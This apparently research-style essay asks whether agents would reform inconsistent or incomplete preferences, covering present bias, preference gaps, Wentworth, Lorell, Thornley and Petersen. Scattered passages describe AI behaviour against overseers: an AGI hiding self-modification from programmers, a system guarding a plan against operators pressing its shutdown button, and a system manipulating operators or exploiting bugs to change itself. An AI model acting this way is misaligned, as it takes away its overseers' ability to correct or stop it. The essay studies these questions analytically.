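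An AGI that can't rewrite its utility function may try to control its later self in other ways. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might reduce that self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information it receives. The later self would know what its predecessor wanted and would mostly agree with it. Because it would also know that its predecessor could think better, it might follow the old plan rather than risk a bad decision of its own. The strategy fails if the later self will face too many different situations for its predecessor to plan for each one. A less intelligent agent may also make poor decisions about everything else.

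Even an agent that can rewrite itself might delay. Miller and Yampolskiy mention that it might want to hide this ability from its programmers, or might be too busy seizing resources that the expansion of the universe will soon put out of reach. Present bias can also cause delay. Suppose the agent that counts every later reward at half faces a choice between 10 and 15 every day from tomorrow on, and would lose 8 on the day it reforms. If it waits until tomorrow, it counts that loss as 4 instead of 8. Waiting also means getting 10 instead of 15 from tomorrow's choice, but it counts that loss of 5 as only 2.5. So the agent plans to reform tomorrow, and tomorrow it will make the same calculation. If it realises that it will keep delaying for ever, it should compare reforming today with never reforming, and it will then reform today if it has at least four such choices ahead.

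### A bias fixed in place

The reformed agent permanently cares more about the day of the change and the days close to it than about other times. This is because it adopted its new utility function to satisfy the preferences it had on that day, when it cared most about the present.

Suppose the agent that rewrote itself on Monday is offered 16 on Tuesday or 23 on Wednesday. It values the first at 1/2 × 16 = 8 and the second at 1/3 × 23, or about 7.7, so it takes the 16. An agent impartial between the two days would wait for the 23. The reformed agent is still impatient, but it is coherent because it would have made the same choice on Monday.

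An agent that rewrote itself a day later would fix a different set of weights:

| Day of the change | Weight on Tuesday | Weight on Wednesday | Weight on Thursday | Choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | Waits for 30 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Takes 16 |

Both agents started with the same way of discounting, and both are now consistent. They choose differently only because one changed its preferences before the reward was within reach.

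The bias matters less as time passes after the change. As abramdemski points out, if an agent fixed its hyperbolic discounting to one point in time, its discounting would flatten out over the rest of its life. The 99th day after the change has a weight of 1/100 and the 100th has 1/101, so by then the agent hardly minds waiting a day. For the agent that counts every later reward at half, the discounting flattens after one day. If it changes on day 0, it gives every day from day 1 onward the same weight of 1/2. Its bias affects only what it does on day 0, when it would still take 10 immediately over 15 on day 1. If it had waited until day 1 to change, it would have taken 10 that day instead of waiting for 15 later.

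Halevy distinguishes three properties of preferences over dated payments. Preferences are stationary if the ranking of two payments stays the same when both are delayed equally. They are time-invariant if they depend on how far away the payments are and not on the calendar date. They are time-consistent if the agent ranks the same dated payments the same way every day. Any two of these properties imply the third. A present-biased agent's preferences aren't stationary, so it can become time-consistent while keeping its bias only by giving up time invariance.

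This isn't necessarily a defect. Millner and Heal argue in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that a society can also make its preferences consistent by giving up time invariance, and that time-invariant social preferences are often problematic. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. Still, it is odd for an agent to care particularly about one Monday just because it reprogrammed itself that day.

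The agent could avoid this oddity by adopting exponential discounting, but that isn't the best choice by its present preferences. Suppose the agent that counts later rewards at half their value adopted a δ of 0.9. On day 1 it would take 14 immediately over 15 on day 2, because the 15 would be worth only 13.5. That would be a mistake by its day 0 preferences, under which the 14 is worth 7 and the 15 is worth 7.5. Strotz thought that people do learn to discount at a constant rate, but he attributed this to parents and social pressure.

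Fixing today's weights can also remove things that the agent enjoys. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, imagines a person with two kinds of reward. She discounts the long-term kind slowly and the short-term kind, such as the pleasure of food, quickly. Every day she starts discounting afresh, so a pleasure that is close at hand can always distract her from her long-term plans. Suppose she multiplies the first kind by 0.99 for each day of delay and the second by 0.5. If she fixes these weights today, then in ten days the short-term reward will have a relative weight of

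(0.5 / 0.99)^10,

or about a thousandth. Before long she will hardly care about food at all.

Armstrong considers giving both kinds of reward the same discount rate, but this would make short-term pleasures far more important in the person's long-term plans than they are now. He also considers choosing new preferences that would roughly keep her present mixture of work and pleasure. Vanessa Kosoy replied that fixing the reward seems correct by definition, since an agent designing its successor will want it to follow the agent's current utility function. This correctly predicts what an agent would do if it judged the future only by its current weights. But if the person is horrified by the thought of no longer enjoying food, her current weights leave out something she cares about.

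### Does the later self have a complaint?

The day 1 self does worse by the standards it would have had without the reform. It would have taken a payoff of 10, worth 10 to it, but instead it waits for a payoff of 15 that those standards value at only 7.5. It loses 2.5, as much as the day 0 self gains. If the two amounts are comparable and the day 0 self cared equally about both, the day 0 self would have no reason to make the change. Strotz doubted that such comparisons are any easier than comparisons between different people.

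The day 0 self might defend the change as a resolution that benefits the agent as a whole. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) examines the related idea that resisting temptation is a form of cooperation among an agent's selves at different times. The paper objects that the later self never agreed to the resolution, because it didn't exist when the earlier self made it. It compares the later self to a farmer who returns from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field without being asked. The neighbour hopes for help in return, but the farmer never promised any. If both selves are instead the same person, she has simply changed her mind, and it is unclear why she should still act on her old preferences.

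The earlier self has a better defence if the later preference is a passing confusion about what the agent really wants. The television viewer returns to her original view once the second episode is over, which may be evidence that she was briefly confused. But the paper also mentions a woman who resolves not to have an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her request may represent what she cares about better than her earlier resolution does.

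The confusion defence is weak for the present-biased agent because it has the same bias every day. On day 0 it would take 10 immediately rather than wait a day for 15. The day 1 self could fairly complain that the day 0 self won't let it take a smaller reward immediately, even though the day 0 self would do the same.

Strotz compared the situation to a family of brothers living on the income from an estate. The oldest decides how to divide it, and each year he dies and the next oldest takes over. The brother in charge might set up a trust that his successors can't revoke. Strotz saw no clear answer to whose wishes should count. He was willing to let a person commit her future spending as long as the commitment began a couple of years later, because he trusted her to judge fairly between two distant dates. He worried more about decisions that would satisfy her immediately but leave her worse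 off later. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) similarly observes that no self can carry out its ideal plan unless one viewpoint is privileged and has the power to lock in policy, which the agent may later regret.

The later selves' complaint gives the day 0 self no reason to hold back if it doesn't care how they would have judged the change. Their ability to resist it matters more, and that depends on whether the day 0 self binds them or rewrites their preferences. Binding leaves their preferences unchanged, just as Ulysses still wants to be untied when he hears the Sirens. If the day 0 self only commits the agent to waiting, then on day 1 the agent still prefers the 10 and will pay up to 2.5 to escape. The commitment is useless if the agent can break it for less than that, and a day 0 self that foresees this won't pay for it. Strotz likewise expected people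 who borrowed in order to bind themselves to try to default on their debts.

After a complete rewrite, the agent on day 1 doesn't want to undo the change. It values the 10 at 5 and the 15 at 7.5, just as it did on day 0, so it would consider restoring its old preferences a mistake. It never develops the preferences that would have made it object to the rewrite. We can expect it to protect its new preferences, like the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described.

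A partial rewrite is less secure. If the agent writes down new weights but keeps the mechanism that moves its bias forward each morning, it may wake up wanting to erase them, and it may also find a way round them. Miller and Yampolskiy's proposed function depends on how much time has passed since the change, which, according to relativity, depends on the agent's speed and the strength of gravity around it. They suggest that an agent only partly constrained by its past wishes might fly at close to the speed of light, or stay near a black hole, to change how much time has passed for it. The earlier self would have to anticipate this when choosing which clock to use.

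## Would an agent with gaps in its preferences fill them?

An agent has a gap in its preferences when it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Gaps violate completeness, but they are harder to object to than preferences that run in a circle or shift from day to day, because an agent with gaps may never pay to undo its own decisions. It has a reason to fill them only if they leave it worse off by the preferences it already has. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, first argued that gaps need not leave an agent worse off, and later argued that they do.

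### A committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. An indifferent agent would swap the two back and forth as long as the swaps were free, but this agent keeps whichever it has, so nobody can lead it through a cycle of trades.

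Wentworth compared the agent to a committee that changes its pizza only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Both accept a move from plain cheese to either topping, because one gains and the other loses nothing. Each vetoes any swap that removes the topping he wants. Wentworth argued that a committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles, although some preferences need more than two members.

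He applied the idea to financial markets. Each trader may have a utility function, but the market as a whole has none, because its behaviour depends on which traders hold the wealth, and the traders never spontaneously redistribute it. Markets are also a standard example of a system that is hard to exploit, so they seemed to show that a system could keep gaps in its preferences and waste nothing.

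### Trading away the vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell retracted this argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). The argument had allowed the members of a committee to trade goods but not to sign contracts. With contracts, the members can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell credit the main idea to Nate Soares, who retells a conversation with Wentworth in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

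In their example, John and David have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

They accept a new pizza only if both prefer it to the one they have. John therefore vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but these vetoes stop them from getting there by way of anchovy. So before any offers arrive, each agrees to give up that veto. Together they now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, with no gaps.

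Whether this contract suits both of them depends on which offers they expect. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they start with mushroom, there is a 20% chance that someone offers anchovy. If they start with anchovy, there is a 60% chance that someone offers pepperoni. No other offers come. David then loses by the simple contract, because he gives up anchovy more often than he gains it. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. Here, John always gives up his veto, while David gives up his with a probability of 1/3:

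| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 40% | 30% | 30% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| David gives his up with probability 1/3 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The randomised contract leaves the chance of anchovy at 50% and moves 10 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni, so both men gain.

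The general argument follows the same steps:

1. Find three options X, Y and Z such that the agent prefers Y to X but has no preference between Z and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete.
2. With some probability, add a preference for Z over X. With another probability, add a preference for Y over Z.
3. Raising the first probability makes Z more common, and raising the second makes it less common. Set them so that Z is exactly as common as before.
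4. The only remaining effect is that Y sometimes replaces X, which the agent already preferred.

An agent can repeat this until no such trio is left. Its options then fall into consistently ranked groups, with no preferences between options in the same group. Using each group's rank as the utility of its options gives a utility function that fits the agent's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only the preferences of utility maximisers are stable once an agent can make contracts, precommit or modify itself. They acknowledge that the members might fail to agree on how to share the gains, a problem that also arises for equal motives within one person.

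They presented the argument as an intuitive sketch and listed several weaknesses. For example, it requires John and David to have similar beliefs about which offers they will get. If David expects many more offers of pepperoni than John does, there may be no probability that suits them both, although they might be able to bet on their disagreement.

Markets provide a rough test. Most economists still think real markets don't behave like a single utility maximiser. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, an outsider could arrange the missing contracts and keep a share of the gains. They accept this, and suggest the hard part would be designing and marketing contracts whose benefits ordinary people could see. But if those gains have gone unclaimed for so long, even a real incentive to fill gaps may have little effect.

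### An egg, an album and a coin

A simpler case, using an illustration from Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023, written as EJT), separates the gain from what produces it. Someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg (A) and her long-lost wedding album (B). Adding a dollar to either one (making it A+ or B+) doesn't make her prefer it to the other, though she does prefer A+ to A and B+ to B.

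Now suppose a fair coin decides what she starts with. On heads she has the egg and can swap it for the album and a dollar. On tails she has the album and can swap it for the egg and a dollar. We can represent her as a committee of two. The egg member assigns 4 to A+, 3 to A, 2 to B+ and 1 to B. The album member assigns 4 to B+, 3 to B, 2 to A+ and 1 to A. There are four possible plans:

| Plan | Result on heads | Result on tails | Egg member's expected utility | Album member's expected utility |
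|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never swap | A | B | 2 | 2 |
| Always swap | B+ | A+ | 3 | 3 |
| Always end up with the egg | A | A+ | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Always end up with the album | B+ | B | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If each member vetoes any swap that he dislikes, she never swaps. Committing in advance to both swaps is better for both members. This doesn't depend on the numbers, since a member with utility function u gains

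1/2 × [u(A+) − u(A)] + 1/2 × [u(B+) − u(B)],

which is positive for anyone who likes the extra dollar. She has the same chance of the egg and the same chance of the album as before, and she always gets a dollar as well.

Yet once the coin has landed, she has no preference for swapping. If it lands heads, she would give up the egg for the album and a dollar, and if it lands tails, the album for the egg and a dollar. She has a gap in both cases. Francis and Gustafsson discuss a conflict of this kind in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Under Statewise Maximality, she need not disprefer a gamble that is guaranteed not to give her an outcome she disprefers, so she may be content never to swap. Under Stochastic Dominance, she must prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of outcomes she likes better, so she must prefer always swapping. Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic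 Dominance.

If her gaps come from two members who each maximise expected utility, she has a clear reason to commit, because both members want her to. But she may instead have no view about eggs and albums, in which case she has a reason to commit only if she cares about her overall chances in the way Stochastic Dominance requires.

Even if she commits, she may not have filled any gaps. She might come to prefer B+ to A and A+ to B, or she might keep all her gaps and merely plan to make both swaps. Suppose that a week later someone offers her a choice between the egg and the album plus a dollar, with no coin toss. If she now prefers B+ to A, she will take the album and the dollar. If she only made a plan for the coin toss, she may take either. She gains the same dollar from the coin toss either way, so the dollar gives her no reason to do more than plan.

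Her new preferences might also still have gaps. Among these four options, she would rank the two with a dollar above the two without, and Wentworth and Lorell would count her as a utility maximiser. But if the egg with two dollars became a fifth option, she might prefer it to the egg with one dollar and have no preference between either of them and the album with one dollar. Her preferences would then be strongly incomplete again.

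### Looking further ahead

In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's post, Thornley objected that their result depends on a short-sighted rule. Their agent compares each offer only with what it currently has. If it holds the egg and someone offers the album, it refuses, even if it could then trade the album for the egg and a dollar.

Thornley proposed a different rule, Caprice, under which the agent considers whole sequences of trades. It rejects a sequence if another is at least as good by each of its utility functions and better by at least one, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that knows it can trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, won't just keep the egg. It will end up with either the album or the egg plus a dollar, without needing to acquire a preference for the album over the egg.

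The same rule works for the coin toss. Never swapping is the only one of the four plans that is worse than another by both members' standards, so the agent rejects only that plan. But it has to stick to its plan after the toss, because if it decided afresh, it could keep the egg on heads and the album on tails, which is the plan it rejected. An agent that doesn't yet stick to plans may therefore have a reason to change its decision procedure, but it can do so without changing its preferences.

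Thornley concluded that the argument for filling gaps has a problem whether or not the agent can see the whole sequence of trades. If it can, it can avoid the loss by using Caprice. If it can't, it doesn't know it is missing anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

Wentworth and Lorell had noticed the underlying problem, which is that John and David ignore the future when they accept or refuse a pizza but consider it carefully when they sign their contract. Wentworth and Lorell said that this combination would make sense if a far-sighted designer, or a process such as evolution or training, shaped the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley agreed that a designer might have reason to fill such an agent's gaps. But then the designer, not the agent, would have made the agent more coherent.

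He also argued that filling the gaps doesn't always help even a designer. Suppose a short-sighted agent is equally likely to face two situations. In one, it chooses between the egg and an album that it could later exchange for the egg and a dollar. In the other, it chooses between the album and an egg that it could later exchange for the album and a dollar. The agent can't tell these situations apart, and it picks the egg with probability p. It misses a better option if it takes the egg in the first situation or the album in the second, so the probability of a mistake is

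1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − p) = 1/2.

The designer can make the agent always prefer the egg, or always prefer the album, and it will still go wrong half the time.

### When the agent doesn't know what offers will come

Wentworth replied that an agent may plan carefully and still not know which trades it will be able to make, so foresight isn't enough. When John and David get an offer to swap their mushroom pizza for anchovy, they don't know whether they will later get an offer of pepperoni. He also thought that small, fully known sequences of choices were a poor model of real environments, and that rules like Caprice rely on such sequences.

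Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain sequence of trades as a gamble and apply the same rule. Suppose the agent holds A and can trade it for B, after which there is a 50% chance that it can trade B for A+. If it would make the second trade with probability p, then trading away A gives it a gamble that yields A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. The agent will make the first trade if it prefers this gamble to A. If it has no preference between them, neither choice is a mistake.

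He illustrated this with careers. A is a career as an accountant, A+ is the same career with slightly better pay, and B is a career as a musician. The agent scores each career for love and for money:

- Accountant: 0 for love, 10 for money.
- Better-paid accountant: 0 for love, 11 for money.
- Musician: 10 for love, 0 for money.

It hasn't settled how much love is worth relative to money, so it prefers one career to another only if that career does at least as well at both ends of a range of weights, and better at one. At one end love has a weight of 0.6 and money 0.4, and at the other end the weights are reversed. If p is 0.2, accepting the gamble gives it a 10% chance of the better-paid accounting career and a 90% chance of the career in music. The expected scores are 9 for love and 1.1 for money. With more weight on love, this is worth

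0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1.1 = 5.84,

compared with 4 for accounting. With more weight on money, it is worth

0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 4.26,

compared with 6. The agent has a gap between the gamble and accounting, and it isn't obviously irrational to stay an accountant.

Another participant objected that it would be a mistake to keep A. If the chance to get A+ came up, the agent would have missed something better, and if it didn't, the agent would have lost nothing it preferred to B. This reasoning treats a gap as a tie. Thornley pointed out that a general rule of this kind leads to circular preferences. Write A− and B− for the egg and the album with a dollar taken away, and consider two gambles on another coin:

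- Gamble 1: B− on heads, A+ on tails.
- Gamble 2: A− on heads, B+ on tails.

If the agent treats gaps as ties, it must prefer B to Gamble 1, because B is better on heads and there is a gap on tails. It must prefer Gamble 1 to A, because there is a gap on heads and A+ is better than A on tails. By the same reasoning, it must prefer A to Gamble 2, and Gamble 2 to B. These preferences form a cycle, even though the rule was meant to push the agent toward coherence.

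The same participant tried to construct an example where an agent following Caprice would pay to complete its preferences. The example required the agent to sometimes choose A in a known sequence that could have led to A+. The participant later realised that Caprice never permits this and concluded that the rule makes self-modification pointless.

### What the coherence theorems leave out

Thornley had already argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that writers on AI overlook gaps in preferences. These writers often cite theorems as proof that an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. Thornley went through the theorems and found none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility to their axioms and doesn't involve dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated strategies, but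 it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. According to Thornley, Omohundro ignored completeness when he tried to derive expected utility from the avoidance of exploitation.

Money pumps are different because they are arguments with premises one can reject. The usual pump against gaps starts with an agent that holds A and can exchange it for B, then exchange B for A−, which is A with a dollar less. The agent has no preference against either exchange, so it might make both and lose a dollar, but it doesn't have to. Thornley suggests that it follow a policy of never choosing an option if it strictly prefers one it turned down earlier. An agent with this policy that has exchanged A for B will refuse A−.

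He also shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy would make it act against its preferences only if it ruled out B, because the agent prefers A to B, and left C available, which the agent likes less than B. But then, by transitivity, the agent would prefer A to both. It would have foreseen this choice and kept A.

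This matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also questions one of Gustafsson's principles, Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, what an agent can rationally choose depends only on the options it still has, not on those it turned down earlier. An agent that refuses A− because it once had A violates this principle. But it uses its past choices only to decide between options that its preferences don't rank, so it is hard to see what it loses by considering them.

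### Petersen's rule

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a policy of this kind into a formal rule and proves that agents with gaps can use it to avoid dominated strategies. The rule refines Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015) proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Strong Maximality, an agent first eliminates every option that it ranks strictly below another. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as one it has eliminated. Suppose it prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and is indifferent between the egg alone and a necklace. It eliminates the egg alone and therefore also the necklace, even if it has no direct preference between the necklace and the egg with a dollar.

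Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), applies to plans. At each point the agent considers the plans still available and keeps those that pass Bradley's test. It then discards any that it ranked below another plan at an earlier point. In the money pump, the agent that has exchanged its egg for the album has no preference between keeping the album and taking the egg with a dollar less. But it earlier ranked ending up with the egg and a dollar less below keeping the egg, so it keeps the album. The agent's history affects its choice only when its preferences don't settle it, and the agent never has to choose an option when it prefers another one available.

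Petersen proved that a DSM agent that knows what decisions lie ahead never ends up with an outcome when it could have reached one it strictly prefers. The result also holds when there are chance events, provided their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do after them. If the agent reasons backward from its final decisions, predicting its own later choices, the result holds without this condition.

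Wentworth suggested that an agent with gaps would still precommit, as a committee would. Petersen replied that his results rule this out, because if no other sequence of actions would be better by the agent's own preferences, it can't gain by committing to one. He asked for an example of a commitment that the agent itself, not just its supposed members, would strictly prefer to following DSM.

This reply is strong for an agent that already uses DSM, but weaker for one that uses vetoes and has to decide what to become. That agent has a reason to change, and it might fill its gaps, adopt DSM or just make a plan for the particular situation. Petersen's proofs show that it can avoid the losses without filling its gaps, but not which change it would make.

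### Does the agent behave as if it had no gaps?

An agent that never fills the gaps in its preferences might still come to act as if it had. Petersen calls this trammelling, and he distinguishes it from merely making a choice. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will reach the hay, but it could have chosen the water, and its choice doesn't show that it prefers hay.

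Trammelling can occur when the agent discovers new options. Suppose it gives up the egg for the album, and only then learns that it could exchange the album for the egg with a dollar less. It has no preference between the album and this new option, but DSM now requires it to keep the album. Petersen proved a limit on this effect for cases without chance events. Suppose the options fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. However many new options it discovers, it can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes.

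The proof assumes that if the agent can compare X with Y, and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. This is false for many ordinary gaps. The woman can't compare the egg with her album, but she might prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album, and she can compare the egg plus a million dollars with the egg alone. Petersen's assumption would then imply that she can compare the egg alone with the album. The limit therefore applies only to gaps that would remain however much either option was improved.

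Wentworth objected that Petersen had defined the problem away. As he understood DSM, the agent somehow picks one of several acceptable plans at the start, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If so, all the trammelling happens at the beginning, and the agent acts much the same afterward whether or not we could have predicted which plan it would pick.

Wentworth was concerned about this because Thornley hopes to use gaps to design AI systems that people can switch off. Roughly, such a system would have preferences among futures in which it shuts down at the same time, but no preference between futures in which it shuts down at different times. It would have no reason to use resources to prevent someone from pressing the shutdown button, or to get someone to press it. Wentworth argued that if the system commits itself at the start to a plan in which nobody presses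 the button, it may protect that plan against its operators.

Another participant described how this might happen even without a random choice. Suppose a system's button is unpressed, and the system sees a way to let someone press it and later return to an unpressed state that it prefers to the first. This is the same as going from the egg through the album to the egg with a dollar. If the system refuses because it can't compare pressed with unpressed states, it passes up a guaranteed gain, but if it accepts, it is acting to influence the button. The participant expected a far-sighted agent that ignored such routes to notice what it was missing and modify itself to use them.

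Petersen replied that DSM already takes these routes into account. The agent may end up with either the album or the egg with a dollar, and it has no reason to favour either, so it has nothing to correct. He also denied that complete preferences would describe the agent equally well. Suppose it chooses the album over the egg with a dollar, and we represent it as indifferent between them. We would then predict that it will always choose the album with a dollar over the egg with a dollar. But it might choose either, because it still has a gap in its preferences.

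In a similar example from Thornley, an agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+. If its preferences were complete, the first two trades would mean that it was indifferent between A and B, so it would have to prefer B+ to A. An agent with gaps can make all three decisions without acting against any preference.

These replies are convincing about the agent's preferences. An agent can take a route through the album without preferring the album to the egg, just as a traveller can change trains in Reading without preferring Reading to home. But Wentworth was worried about what the agent does to the button, and there it matters little whether the agent acts from a preference or a plan. Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make a system willing to shut down. Thornley's proposal includes further conditions, and Petersen said he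 hadn't yet worked out how an agent that satisfied DSM and all of these conditions would behave.

### Would the gaps last?

An agent that doesn't need to fill its gaps may still have no reason to keep them. Thornley acknowledged this in the discussion with Wentworth and called it a serious limitation of his proposal. The usual reason for an agent to protect its preferences doesn't apply to gaps. If an agent has a gap between X and Y, a new preference for X over Y would only make it choose X, and it currently prefers no available option to X.

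Someone also asked Thornley whether Caprice gradually fills the gaps anyway, since each choice limits what the agent may choose later. He agreed that it could, but only after the agent had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

An agent might sometimes have a reason to keep its gaps. Thornley mentions an argument by the philosopher Tim L. Williamson that filling them will often lead an agent to choose between other options in ways that look bad from its present perspective. Thornley wasn't convinced by a short version of the argument and hadn't yet read the longer one.

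The egg and the album show how one way of filling gaps can be costly. Suppose that, before the coin toss, the woman flips another coin to decide which of her two members will rank everything from then on. If the egg member wins, she always ends up with the egg, and gets the dollar only on tails. If the album member wins, she always ends up with the album, and gets the dollar only on heads. Before either coin lands, each of the four outcomes has a probability of 1/4, so each member expects

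1/4 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 2.5.

If she keeps her gaps and plans to make both swaps, each member expects 3, so she has a reason not to fill her gaps in this way. But she has no such reason to avoid a ranking that puts both options with a dollar above both options without one, because she would also make both swaps with that ranking.

Thornley also suggested training an AI system to want to maintain its present pattern of preferences, including the gaps. Because the system would then prefer to keep the gaps, it would reject proposals to fill them, even those with no other downside. He said he wouldn't want to rely on this.

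## When would an agent go through with the change?

An agent can have a reason to change its preferences and never act on it. AI Impacts lists four conditions that must hold before the prospect of a loss leads an agent to make itself more coherent. The agent must detect the conflict among its preferences, the likely loss must be large enough for it to bother, the loss must push it toward coherence rather than something else, and the agent must be able to change its preferences.

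### Noticing the conflict

A conflict is hard to notice if no single choice reveals it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's case of the self-torturer, a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has settings from 0 to 1,000, and each step up increases the current by so little that he can't feel the difference. Once a week he can compare all the settings, and then he can either stay where he was or go up one step and receive $10,000. He can never permanently go back down.

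He prefers each setting, with its extra money, to the one below it. But he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, where he would be in excruciating pain. If he follows his preference every week, he will end up at setting 1,000 with $10 million and wish he had stayed at 0.

None of his thousand choices looks like a mistake. Yet three settings are enough to show him the circle, as long as he has a preference between 0 and each of the others. One of the settings must be the first that he ranks below 0. Suppose it is 400. Then he prefers 400 to 399, 399 to 0, and 0 to 400. He can find this trio with at most 1,000 comparisons if he thinks of comparing every other setting with 0, but if he checks trios at random, there are more than 166 million of them.

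If an agent strictly prefers one option in every pair, any circle in its preferences contains a circle of three options, so it can look for circles by checking trios. An agent with 100 options has 161,700 trios to check, and one with 200 has about eight times as many. Gaining new options therefore creates many more places where its preferences could conflict. And if its preferences are noisy feelings that it discovers only by choosing, it has to make many choices before it can check them against each other.

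### Is the loss large enough?

Suppose that a conflict would lose an agent 30 units if a certain trader turned up, and that a reform costing 5 would prevent the whole loss. Let p be the chance that the trader comes, L the loss and c the cost of the reform. The agent gains on average by reforming if

p × L > c.

Here that means p × 30 > 5, so the chance has to be greater than one in six. If it is one in ten, the expected loss is only 3, and the agent should stay as it is. But if the agent faces that chance every year, the expected loss over two years is 6, and an agent that will be around that long should reform.

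This assumes that the agent has to reform now or never. If it can wait and see whether the trader comes, it may not need to pay anything. Suppose it would recognise the trader after losing 3 units and could reform then. Waiting costs 3 + 5 = 8 if the trader comes and nothing if he doesn't, so the expected cost is 8p. This is less than the cost of reforming now, which is 5, whenever p is below 5/8. At p = 1/2, the expected cost is 5 for reforming now, 15 for never reforming, and 4 for waiting. We should therefore expect an agent that notices losses quickly to leave many of its conflicts alone until they cause some.

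The agent may also have to pay to find out whether it has a conflict. If p is 1/3 and the agent can't wait, a reform saves it 10 − 5 = 5. If it thinks the chance of such a conflict is even, it should spend at most half of that, 2.5, on looking.

Reforming its preferences takes time and effort that an agent could use for something else. A person who wants more influence over the future might get it faster by earning money or learning a trade than by spending a year working out what she really wants. The comparison changes if she has very long-term plans, because an early reform benefits her on every later occasion.

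### Would the loss push the agent toward coherence?

AI Impacts allows that an agent might respond to a loss by concluding that losing money is good. An agent might also see an advantage in becoming less coherent. In a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robber orders a man called Moe to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children if he refuses. Moe expects the robber to kill them all anyway, so that nobody can describe the getaway car to the police, so he takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He reels about the room, asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive.

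Moe starts out coherent and gains from being incoherent for a few minutes. An agent that already has conflicting preferences could have a similar reason to keep them, if other people can see the conflict and give up on threats because of it.

The self-torturer's losses give him a reason to do something, but it is hard to say what this reason is, since his preferences run in a circle and each setting is worse than some other. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou suggests that people respond to outcomes in ways that go beyond their preferences, and that these responses can mark some outcomes in a circle as acceptable and others as unacceptable. Excruciating pain is unacceptable to the self-torturer, while setting 50 with $500,000 may be fine.

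If Andreou is right, this partly answers Grace's doubt, because the standard the agent uses isn't one of the preferences in the circle. However, the standard only gives him a reason to stop at an acceptable setting. He can do that without ranking all 1,001 settings, or even deciding whether 50 is better than 51. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh has also pointed out that it isn't clear what makes a situation unacceptable to someone.

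### Is the agent able to change?

People have little direct control over their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that irrationality drugs and hypnotists are not normally feasible. AI systems may have more ways to change theirs. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, 2020) mention that a system might manipulate its operator, influence the development of a later AI or exploit its own bugs. They think that a system with enough knowledge and time could make extensive use of even weak, indirect methods.

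Such methods may be too crude for reforming preferences. If a system persuades its operators to retrain it, the retraining may change it without removing the particular conflict it was worried about. Its operators may also notice the change and restore the old version. If they probably will, the reform benefits the agent less and is less likely to be worthwhile.

### Remedies that leave the preferences alone

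An agent that satisfies all four conditions may still be able to avoid the loss without changing its preferences. Suppose Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. He owns C and has $100. A dealer offers him B, then A, then C again, and he ends up with C and $97. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses this example, stresses that the offers are unanticipated. If Alex knew all three were coming, he could refuse them and keep his $3.

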